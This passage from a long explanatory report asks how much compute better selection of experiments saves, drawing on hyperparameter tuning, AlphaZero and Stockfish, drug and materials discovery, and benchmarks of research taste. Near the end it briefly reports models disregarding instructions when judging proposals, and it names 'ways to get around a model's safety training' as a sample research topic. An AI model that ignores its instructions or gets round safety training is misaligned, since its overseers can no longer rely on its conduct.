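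The exception is an agent in the tests by Ferreira and colleagues that could freely rewrite the training code. With Claude Opus 4.6, it reached a loss of 0.9770, against 0.9768 for TPE, which could only change the 14 settings. Being able to invent options therefore brought no measurable benefit within 24 hours, though the test covered a single task and newer models may do better. Inventing options clearly helps over longer periods. Contestants in the speed-run contest, who can change the architecture, the optimizer and the code, achieved a 33-fold speedup, against at most twofold from tuning AdamW's learning rate alone.

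## Game-playing programs: how learned judgment replaced search

Programs that play chess and Go improve from their own results, unlike the tuning programs above, which did not get better at tuning by training better models. They learn from their games which moves are worth examining, and examining better moves gives them better games to learn from. Moves resemble experiments in that examining each one takes compute and most are bad, so games offer a well-measured case of how much compute good judgment can save.

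### Looking ahead

A chess program searches a game tree by trying every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on. Chess positions have about 30 to 35 legal moves on average. With 35, looking four moves ahead (counting both players' moves) gives 35⁴, or about 1.5 million lines of play. A program that considers only three moves in each position has 3⁴ = 81 lines, about 18,500 times fewer.

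Few of these lines reach the end of the game, so the program needs an evaluation function, which estimates from a position alone who is likely to win. The program can also reduce the number of lines by using a policy network, a neural network that gives each legal move a probability of being the one to play.

Traditional chess programs also skip lines, but only when this cannot change the result. Once one reply shows that a move is worse than an alternative, the program can ignore the other replies. This method, called alpha-beta search, needs to examine only 2,449 of the 1.5 million lines if it happens to try the best moves first. A learned policy can skip far more, but it can be wrong. If the best move is among the three moves it considers 90% of the time at each step, the program keeps the best line through all four steps only about 66% of the time.

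AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reduces this risk by never ruling a move out completely. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes one network that supplies both the policy and the evaluation. The search runs many simulations, each following a path from the current position. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The other is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy's probability for the move and *N* is the number of simulations that have tried it. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move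 it tried most often from the current position.

Suppose two moves look equally good so far, but the policy gives one a probability of 60% and the other 1%. The search tries the first move 59 times before its bonus falls to that of the untried second move. Unpromising moves therefore get little compute unless the promising ones turn out worse than expected.

### Positions examined and strength without search

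Learned judgment greatly reduced the amount of search. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives the search figure for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

| Program | Positions examined per second |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | over 100 million |
| Stockfish 8 (2017 match) | 70 million |
| AlphaZero (2017 match) | 80,000 |

AlphaZero played 100 games at one minute per move against Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 4.8 million positions per move, 875 times fewer than Stockfish's 4.2 billion.

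The saving in compute was much smaller, if there was one. AlphaZero ran a large neural network on every position, while Stockfish 8 added up handwritten features such as piece values and king safety. Both had a minute per move, but AlphaZero's four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) could do far more arithmetic in that time than Stockfish's 64 processor threads. A laboratory that uses a large model to choose its experiments has to count that model's compute too.

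Turning off a program's search shows how well it plays on judgment alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They measured strength in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. Without search, playing the move its policy ranked highest, it rated 3,055. That was over 2,000 points lower, but close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that had beaten the European champion by searching on 176 graphics chips.

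Chess programs show the same pattern. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program trained in two and a half days on only eight graphics chips. The table uses several rating scales, so only ratings in the same row can safely be compared.

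| Program | Policy alone | With search | Amount of search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| Eight-chip program (2026) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations |

For the eight-chip program, the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network trained to imitate it rated 2,873 with 100,000 simulations per move, while the original program rated 3,114 with 10,000. The original's better judgment thus more than made up for running a tenth as many simulations, although each simulation takes less compute with the smaller network.

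### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues went further and trained transformers to play chess without search. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, then trained models of up to 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. The model scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, which takes about 30 passes through the network per move.

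The largest model reached a rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Humans resign lost positions while programs play on, programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. In their own tournament, Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position reached 2,935, against the model's 2,299. The model also needed some help from search. In overwhelmingly won positions, many moves scored about equally well, so the model sometimes made no progress and failed to win. The team let Stockfish choose the move in those positions.

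A comparison in *CHSM8* (2026) shows that good judgment can replace a lot of search. Search raises the rating of ChessLFM, another recent chess model, from 1,687 to 2,001, but it also raises the time per move from 24 milliseconds to 759. The smallest transformer from Ruoss and colleagues rates 2,403 on the same scale without search and takes 8 milliseconds per move, which makes it about 400 points stronger than ChessLFM with search, in about a hundredth of the time.

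Further progress may require a different kind of training. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from Chessformer, the strongest current design for playing without search. It argues that learning to imitate a search is poor preparation for playing without one. Leela's policy learns to predict how often the search will try each move, including moves that the search tries and then rejects.

### Current engines use both

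The strongest programs have used better judgment to search more effectively, but they still search a huge number of positions. Stockfish's developers adopted neural evaluation too, choosing a small network that recalculates only what a move has changed, so it is fast enough to run on millions of positions per second. They removed the last of the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1. Version 18, released in January 2026, can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, according to its developers, which is several times Deep Blue's speed.

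The current version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026 and gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a rating list from April 2026 that put Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. But *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, using the new network, won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also played. Leela used search in those tournaments as well.

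Better software also needs much less compute to match the old level of play. The Stockfish developers estimate that version 17 analyzes games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. In competition, though, developers use such savings to let their programs search further ahead. AI laboratories would probably do the same, running as many experiments as before and getting more progress from them.

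### The compute behind the judgment

AlphaZero's small search during play came after a very large search during training. In nine hours of training, it played 44 million games of chess against itself, with 800 simulations per move. Generating the games took 5,000 TPUs, for a total of 45,000 chip-hours. At the reported 40 milliseconds per move, those chip-hours come to about 4 billion moves and 3.2 trillion simulations.

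AlphaZero examined about 4.2 billion fewer positions per move than Stockfish, so after roughly 770 moves, or about a dozen games, it had saved as many positions as the 3.2 trillion simulations used in its training. The training took 45,000 chip-hours, though, which would have been enough for AlphaZero to play 675,000 moves at match speed, or more than 10,000 games. Whether training saves chip time overall depends on how much longer a less trained program would have to search to play equally well.

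The dollar cost of training is unclear. *Search-contempt* (2025) estimates that training such a program probably costs tens of millions of dollars. For the nine-hour run alone, that would be over $200 per chip-hour, which is implausibly high, so the estimate must either cover much more than one run or be too large. The eight-chip program of 2026 used only about 100 billion training simulations, a thirtieth of AlphaZero's number, though nobody has rated the two programs on the same scale.

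*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training and search trade off in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models and had them play with searches of different sizes. On a 9×9 board, training with ten times as much compute cut the search compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

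Jones had expected search to take far less compute than the training it replaced. A search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all the positions that might arise. Training is therefore worthwhile only if the program plays enough games.

Suppose training takes 1 unit of compute. The table shows total compute with that much training and with ten times as much, for different amounts of search over the program's lifetime.

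| Lifetime search with the original training | Total with original training | Total with ten times the training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 6 | 10.3 |
| 9.6 units | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 50 units | 51 | 13.3 |
| 500 units | 501 | 43.3 |

More training reduces total compute only if the original program would use more than about ten times as much compute for playing as it did for training. With the best balance of training and search, a program that will play 10,000 times as many moves needs only about 70 times as much total compute, so compute per move falls by a factor of about 145. This is a growing saving, as defined earlier, because it increases with the number of moves played until there is no search left to remove.

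The searchless transformer would take much longer to recover the compute used to train it. Producing its training labels took the equivalent of running Stockfish for 8,864 days, or about 24 years. If each move it plays saves a search of 1.5 seconds, it has to play about 510 million moves to make up for the labels alone, and it would still be weaker than the search it replaced.

Copying a trained network takes almost no compute, so the compute used to train it can be spread over many users. One program's learned judgment can also improve another's. Volunteers had generated over 2.5 billion games for Leela by mid-2025, and Stockfish's developers now use a Leela network to score the hundreds of billions of positions in their training data. But learned judgment has a limited range. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, much as the learned priors for tuning had to be rebuilt for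 each kind of model.

### How far self-improvement went

The case for using games as a model of AI research rests on the training loop. AlphaGo Zero's search usually found stronger moves than its policy alone would have. Training then adjusted the policy toward those moves, so the next search started from a better policy and found even stronger moves. The program used no human games, and after 36 hours of training it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol.

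Learning from self-play also worked better than imitating experts. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. If a model could learn research taste from its own experiments this way, its skill might not be limited to that of the researchers who built it.

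AlphaGo Zero is a working example of judgment that improves itself, but its improvement slowed down. In the 40-day run that Google DeepMind (2017) describes, it passed AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, within three days. It matched AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, on day 21 and reached 5,185 by day 40. It gained about 1,100 points in the first 18 days after passing AlphaGo Lee, and about 330 in the next 19.

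Jones's exchange rate gives a similar result for compute. If ten times the training replaces 15 times the search, halving the search needed for a given strength takes 1.8 times the total training. On a fixed number of chips, each halving therefore takes 1.8 times as long as the one before. For the saving to compound, each halving would have to take less time than the one before.

Improvement from self-play also plateaus. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which applied AlphaZero's method to the board games Connect Four and Pentago, found that ratings for networks of a given size approach a limit as training continues, so further improvement requires a larger network. Jones's best Hex programs stopped improving because they already played perfectly. AI research has no known equivalent of perfect play, so that limit may be very far off.

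### Where research differs from a game

The first argument against the analogy is that AlphaZero had the exact rules of the game. It could simulate any move perfectly, and a whole game took less than four chip-seconds. Running 44 million of autoresearch's five-minute experiments, one for each game AlphaZero played, would take about 420 chip-years, or a month on 5,000 chips. An AI lab could therefore run that many experiments if very small runs were enough. If each experiment needed 100 chips for a day, the same number would take 12 million chip-years.

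The result of a game is also exact. A single win is weak evidence of whether each move was good, but nobody has to repeat the game to find out who won. In AI research, as described earlier, confirming a small gain takes many repeated runs.

Finally, the goal of chess never changes. A position that was winning early in training is still winning at the end, so a program can keep accumulating knowledge about it. In AI research, every successful idea changes the model that the next idea has to improve. The speed-run contests described earlier are more like a game because they have a fixed target and short runs.

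Learned judgment can also fail badly in unfamiliar positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in 2023 training an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into positions with large ring-shaped groups of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudged. Human experts could learn to use the same strategy. Millions of self-play games had not corrected the weakness, because such positions rarely arose when KataGo played itself.

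Chess programs have similar blind spots. In one drawn tournament game, Stockfish's evaluation showed a winning advantage for over 100 moves although Leela had built a fortress, a defense the attacker cannot break through. Stockfish 18 judges such positions considerably better. Looking further ahead doesn't always help. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in Leela's network, learned preferences for certain moves can override the network's own look-ahead.

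A model that selects experiments would probably be least reliable on ideas unlike any it had seen, and its mistakes would be harder to find than a chess program's. A chess program that misjudges a position may lose the game, which gives its developers something to correct. A laboratory that skips an experiment because a model rated it poorly doesn't find out whether the rating was wrong, as with the wrong priors discussed earlier. AlphaZero's developers added random noise to the policy during training so that the program sometimes tried moves it rated poorly. A laboratory could likewise run some experiments its model rated poorly, but each one would take far more compute than a game of chess.

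## Drug and materials discovery: better candidates, and what happened to cost per success

Drug discovery is a closer match than chess for any research in which confirmation uses most of the budget. A drug company may wait ten years to learn the result of its choices, while a chess program learns it within one game. The drug industry also has a long record to examine. Over several decades it made early tests far cheaper, and more recently it began using AI to choose what to test.

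### From a library of molecules to an approved drug

A company starts with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. It searches a library of molecules for hits, those that act on the target. Chemists modify the best hits until one looks strong and safe enough to be a drug, and test it in cells and animals. The company then tests this candidate in people, in three phases. The table shows the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) outline of the phases, as summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

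| Phase | People | Question | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | about 70% |
| 2 | up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | about 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than the alternative? | 25 to 30% |

At these rates, about 6% of the candidates that enter Phase 1 get through. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives 7.9%. It says the whole process takes 10 to 15 years and costs $879 million to $2.6 billion per approved drug, depending on the estimate.

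### Virtual screening

Computational selection has saved the most at the first step. According to *vScreenML v2.0*, companies can physically screen at most about 2 million compounds, while the supplier Enamine offers about 29 billion make-on-demand compounds. Docking software searches these catalogs by fitting a model of each molecule into a model of the target protein and scoring the fit. Researchers then order and test only some of the best-scoring molecules.

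*G protein-coupled receptors* describes a study in which Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor. Of the top-ranked molecules they tested, 24% were hits. Nobody tested a random sample, but they estimated from how hit rates fell with docking score that 1 in 873 molecules in the library would bind well, at a concentration of 1 micromolar or less. Only 30 of the 81 new types of hit were that strong. If the same proportion applies to all the hits, about 9% of the tested molecules bound well, roughly 80 times the estimated rate for random picks. In a follow-up on a melatonin receptor, 39% of the tested molecules were active.

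Lyu and colleagues also had experts inspect the high-scoring molecules and choose among them. This produced more potent molecules but not a higher hit rate.

The advantage seems to grow with the size of the library. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger library had about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules, and its hits were more potent. But the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search, too few for a reliable comparison of hit rates.

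Researchers can also apply selection to the docking. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* points out that they usually look at only the top 0.01% or 0.001% of a library, so docking just those molecules would give the theoretical maximum saving, a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

### Eroom's law

Drugs became more expensive to develop even as screening became cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) examines this trend, called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards, after the law that describes the steady improvement of computer chips). From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, so the cost per drug rose nearly 100-fold.

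Over part of the same period, chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many molecules per year. From the mid-1990s, automated screening cut the cost of testing a library against a protein tenfold, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Yet a candidate that entered clinical trials was more likely to fail than one in the 1970s.

Costs might have risen even faster without better screening, so these figures don't prove it was useless. Each good drug also makes the next one harder to justify, since a new treatment has to improve on the ones patients already have. Scannell and Bosley are skeptical of the common explanation that companies found the easy drugs first. They object that people who give this explanation usually judge how easy a drug was to find by how productive research was at the time, which is circular.

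The trend has since eased. Approvals rose from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better laboratory models of certain cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that productivity in clinical development improved again in 2025, mainly because of better late-stage results.

### When a better test outweighs more testing

Scannell and Bosley's own explanation concerns predictive validity, or how well an early test ranks candidates in the order they would rank in people. They measure it by the correlation between the two rankings, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. In their model, each candidate has a test score and a true value, and both follow a bell curve. The company advances candidates that score above one threshold, and a candidate succeeds if its true value is above another. Testing more candidates lets the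 company raise the score threshold.

Suppose 1% of candidates would succeed. The table applies the model to a company that advances the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 tested, and to one that advances the top-scoring candidate out of 10,000.

| Correlation with results in people | Share of advanced candidates that succeed, top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% |
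| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |

Scannell and Bosley find that over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improves the success rate more than testing ten times as much. At a correlation of 0.1, ten times as much testing raises the success rate only from 2.3% to 2.6%, while raising the correlation to 0.2 doubles it. At 0.4, ten times as much testing raises the rate from 14% to 21%, while raising the correlation by 0.1 instead brings it to 23%. They suspect that many drug researchers would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise.

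Adding more tests of the same kind does not make up for poor ones. In one modeled case, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 with the candidates' true value requires 14 candidates for every good one found. Two tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.7, require 33, and three with a correlation of 0.6 require 70, because each test also rejects good candidates. The tests are assumed to correlate as strongly with one another as with the true value, so later tests partly repeat the earlier ones.

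Scannell and Bosley suggest that success lowers predictive validity. A disease with a good laboratory model soon gets a good drug, and researchers then move on to diseases whose models are worse. This fits the history, but nobody has shown that it caused Eroom's law. To measure predictive validity precisely, a company would have to try many candidates in people, including those its tests had rejected.

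### Genetic evidence and success in trials

Genetic studies can help researchers choose better drug targets. If people born with a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may prevent or treat it. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease with published genetic associations. Programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as those without it. The figure rose to 3.7 when the support came from a catalog of mostly single-gene disorders, where it is clearer which gene is responsible. In most areas of medicine, the advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3, when trials test whether a drug works.

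Geneticists discovered most of this support after the drug programs had begun, so the 2.6-fold figure doesn't directly measure what happens when companies choose targets based on genetic evidence. King, Davis and Degner (2019) provide the best evidence on that in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* They tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene disorders.

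Companies have made little use of the advantage. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8% of programs in clinical trials, against 4.2% of those no longer in development, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason is the long delay between discovery and testing, since drug programs that started from a genetic finding took an average of 13 years to reach their first trial.

A list of genes associated with a disease is still a poor list of drug targets. For type 2 diabetes, 4 of 19 genes with single-gene evidence (21%) were targets of marketed drugs. Among genes found only through large population studies, 1 of 217 found before 2020 was a target, as were 2 of 645 found since. The two yields are similar, so useful targets may not be running out, though the numbers are tiny.

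### AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

Jayatunga and colleagues produced the most widely cited count of AI-discovered drugs by following the pipelines of companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in their count, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase 1, or about 87%, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65%. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate. With only ten drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

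*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it, and AI appears to be good at designing molecules with suitable properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which a better molecule cannot guarantee. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who argue less flatteringly that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

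A newer analysis by the research firm IQVIA compared AI-enabled programs at small drug companies with other programs at similar small companies. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of the AI-enabled programs succeeded in Phase 1, substantially more than the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2. That counts in AI's favor, because if AI were merely getting weak drugs through Phase 1, more of the AI-enabled programs should have failed in Phase 2. But the sample was small, and success rates across the industry had not changed from the year before.

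Few AI-discovered drugs have reached the later phases of clinical trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase 1 and 8 had completed Phase 2. No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from the Japanese company Takeda. It did better than the existing drug Sotyktu in a direct comparison, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. The FDA expects to decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Its discoverer, Nimbus, combined physics simulations with machine learning, so people disagree about whether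 AI discovered it. Zasocitinib and Sotyktu both block the protein TYK2, so zasocitinib is a better molecule for a target already known to work.

Rentosertib, a lung-disease drug from Insilico Medicine, is a stronger test because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, going from target to optimized molecule took about 18 months instead of the typical four to five years. In a Phase 2a trial, patients' lung function improved more at higher doses, but the trial had only 71 patients (*Redefining drug discovery*). Other programs have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*), and Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy (*AI in Drug Discovery*).

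### A tenfold saving over the whole pipeline

A simplified pipeline shows how savings at one stage affect the cost of an approved drug. Suppose a company spends $20 million to find each candidate, then $15 million on Phase 1, $40 million on Phase 2 and $150 million on Phase 3. Half the candidates pass Phase 1, 40% of the rest pass Phase 2, and half of those pass Phase 3. The company then needs ten candidates for one approval. All ten go through Phase 1, five reach Phase 2 and two reach Phase 3:

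10 × $20 million + 10 × $15 million + 5 × $40 million + 2 × $150 million = $850 million

The costs are illustrative, but the $650 million for trials is close to the $671 million average that *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives for cancer drugs, including failures.

| Change | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $850 million | |
| Finding candidates costs a tenth as much | $670 million | 1.3-fold |
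| 87.5% pass Phase 1 | $700 million | 1.2-fold |
| Both of these | $597 million | 1.4-fold |
| 80% pass Phase 2 | $575 million | 1.5-fold |
| 65% pass Phase 2 and 80% pass Phase 3 | $399 million | 2.1-fold |

Cutting the cost of finding candidates tenfold cuts the total cost 1.3-fold, and finding them for free would save no more than that. If the initial screen accounts for a tenth of the cost of finding a candidate, making it a hundred times cheaper reduces the total cost by just over 2%.

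Raising the Phase 1 success rate to the level Jayatunga and colleagues found saves little, because the additional candidates that pass are no more likely to work in patients. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate saves more than a tenfold cheaper search and the better Phase 1 rate combined. In the last row, every program is 2.6 times as likely to be approved, as Minikel and colleagues found for genetic support, and the whole improvement comes in Phases 2 and 3. This saves the most because it prevents failures that occur after most of the money has been spent.

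### Self-driving laboratories

Materials researchers can confirm many results in hours or days, so better selection should save them more than it saves drug researchers. In a self-driving laboratory, a program picks each experiment, usually by Bayesian optimization, and robots carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 33 measurements of the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the program needs. The factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

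| Number of settings varied | Measurements | Median factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 25 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | 1.4 to 100 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 7.4 | 2 to 61 |

Adesiji and colleagues conclude that the factor tends to increase with the number of settings (the dimension of the search). In the grouped figures, most of the increase occurs between three and four settings, with no clear rise after that. The studies also used different targets and reference methods, which may matter more than the number of settings.

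The highest factor comes from a search for metal films that conduct well and can be made at low temperature. In a simulation built from earlier experiments, the program needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples. Only seven of the 33 factors come from studies that physically ran both methods, and the median of those seven is 18.

Most of the comparisons are with random sampling or a regular grid, and few are with people. In one comparison with people that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 expert chemists and a program each tried to improve the yield of a reaction, using a table of results from earlier experiments. The chemists' knowledge helped most at the start, when there were few results to learn from, and their yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the program had overtaken them on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none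 of the chemists did.

The program's lead in quality over random sampling is also temporary, typically peaking after 10 to 20 experiments per setting and then shrinking. As in hyperparameter tuning, people chose the ranges that the laboratories in these comparisons searched.

### GNoME, A-Lab and what counts as new

Two projects from 2023 searched for new crystals rather than just adjusting settings. Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind built GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a proposed crystal would be stable. They checked the most promising candidates with quantum-mechanical calculations, trained the network on the results and repeated the cycle. The share of candidates that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80%. The search found 2.2 million structures that the calculations rated as stable relative to previously known materials. About 380,000 of these remained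 stable when also compared with one another.

The network's predictions improved as it learned from its own results, much as AlphaZero's did. But once 80% of proposals pass, better selection can raise the hit rate by at most a quarter. Passing the calculations is also only a proxy for yielding a useful material. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds.

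Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 of 58 predicted new compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share positions in the crystal at random. The predictions had assigned each element its own positions, which made the compounds look new. A-Lab's developers defended the project as a demonstration that a laboratory could plan and carry out syntheses without people.

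If Leeman and colleagues are right, the experiments produced no new materials, however quickly the robots worked. The automated analysis of the products had become the weakest step, so a faster laboratory would only have produced more of the same errors.

### Which lessons apply to AI research

AI laboratories also rely on imperfect proxies. They use small training runs to predict the results of large ones, roughly as drug developers use animal tests to predict the results of human trials. Scannell and Bosley's model therefore suggests that a laboratory may gain more from small runs that better predict large ones than from ten times as many small runs. Their account of how good tests become less useful over time could also apply. If researchers first adopt the ideas that small runs detect reliably, the good ideas that remain will be the ones small runs tend to miss.

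However, an AI laboratory can measure how good its proxies are. It can take a sample of ideas that failed in small runs, test them at a larger scale and calculate the correlation between the small-run and large-run results. This uses compute, but it takes only days or weeks and puts no patients at risk. A drug company can rarely justify giving people a drug that failed in animals.

AI research also has no equivalent of the years spent recruiting patients and watching for side effects. Rentosertib's developers saved about three years in discovery but still had to run clinical trials. An AI laboratory that finds a good training method can use it in its next model, and can often test several methods in the same large run. Selection could therefore reduce the cost per success more in AI research than in medicine. How much more depends on how large the confirmation runs have to be.

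## How well people and models foresee which experiments will work

Selecting experiments well depends on telling good ideas from bad ones before testing them. In AI research, that skill would have to come from experienced researchers or from models that have learned from past experiments. In some tests of this skill, people or models choose between proposals, and in others they predict a measured result. In the most demanding tests, they propose ideas, which someone then tries out.

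### Choosing the proposals that researchers prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

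At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another agreed only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when the first researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of those pairs.

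The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the weakest did so about 41% of the time. With only 92 pairs, guessing could produce almost any score in that range. Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other newer models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

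One cause is that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

A low score does not show that a model would choose worse experiments, because nobody ran the proposals. An answer counts as right if it matches the proposal a confident researcher preferred, so a model that predicted results better than researchers would lose points wherever they were wrong. About 23% of the disagreements came from different beliefs about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would generalize. Another 21% came from different views of how much weight to give importance, novelty and tractability. Baig and colleagues rely on human judgment because some safety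 research, such as forecasting the risks of future systems, has no result to check it against.

Other benchmarks use citations instead. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared the core ideas of 38 reinforcement learning papers. All three were poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. But citations also depend on fashion and on who wrote the paper, so they are weak evidence of whether a method works.

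### Scores before and after the experiments

Researchers' opinions of a proposal would still be useful if they predicted results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this by having 43 researchers carry out ideas for prompting language models. Reviewers had scored the ideas before anyone tried them. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from them, without knowing whether a human expert or an AI agent had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers. In a separate review, reviewers who also didn't know who had written the ideas scored the results. The table shows average scores for effectiveness, from 1 to 10.

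| Source of idea | Number | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after the experiments | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 24 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Human experts | 19 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |

Before the experiments, reviewers clearly preferred the AI's ideas. Afterward those ideas scored lower than the human ones, although the difference could be due to chance.

The correlations matter more for selection, because a laboratory needs to know which ideas in a group are best. In Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery, more than nine in ten of the top-scoring candidates fail when the correlation is this low. But these correlations are very uncertain. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Each idea also had only a few reviewers, and disagreement among them makes the measured correlation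 smaller than it would be with perfect scores.

### Predicting which idea wins

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, scored predictions against measured results. Each question describes two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways to get around a model's safety training, and asks which one did better on most of the benchmarks used. Both results come from the same conference paper so that the conditions match. The test has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

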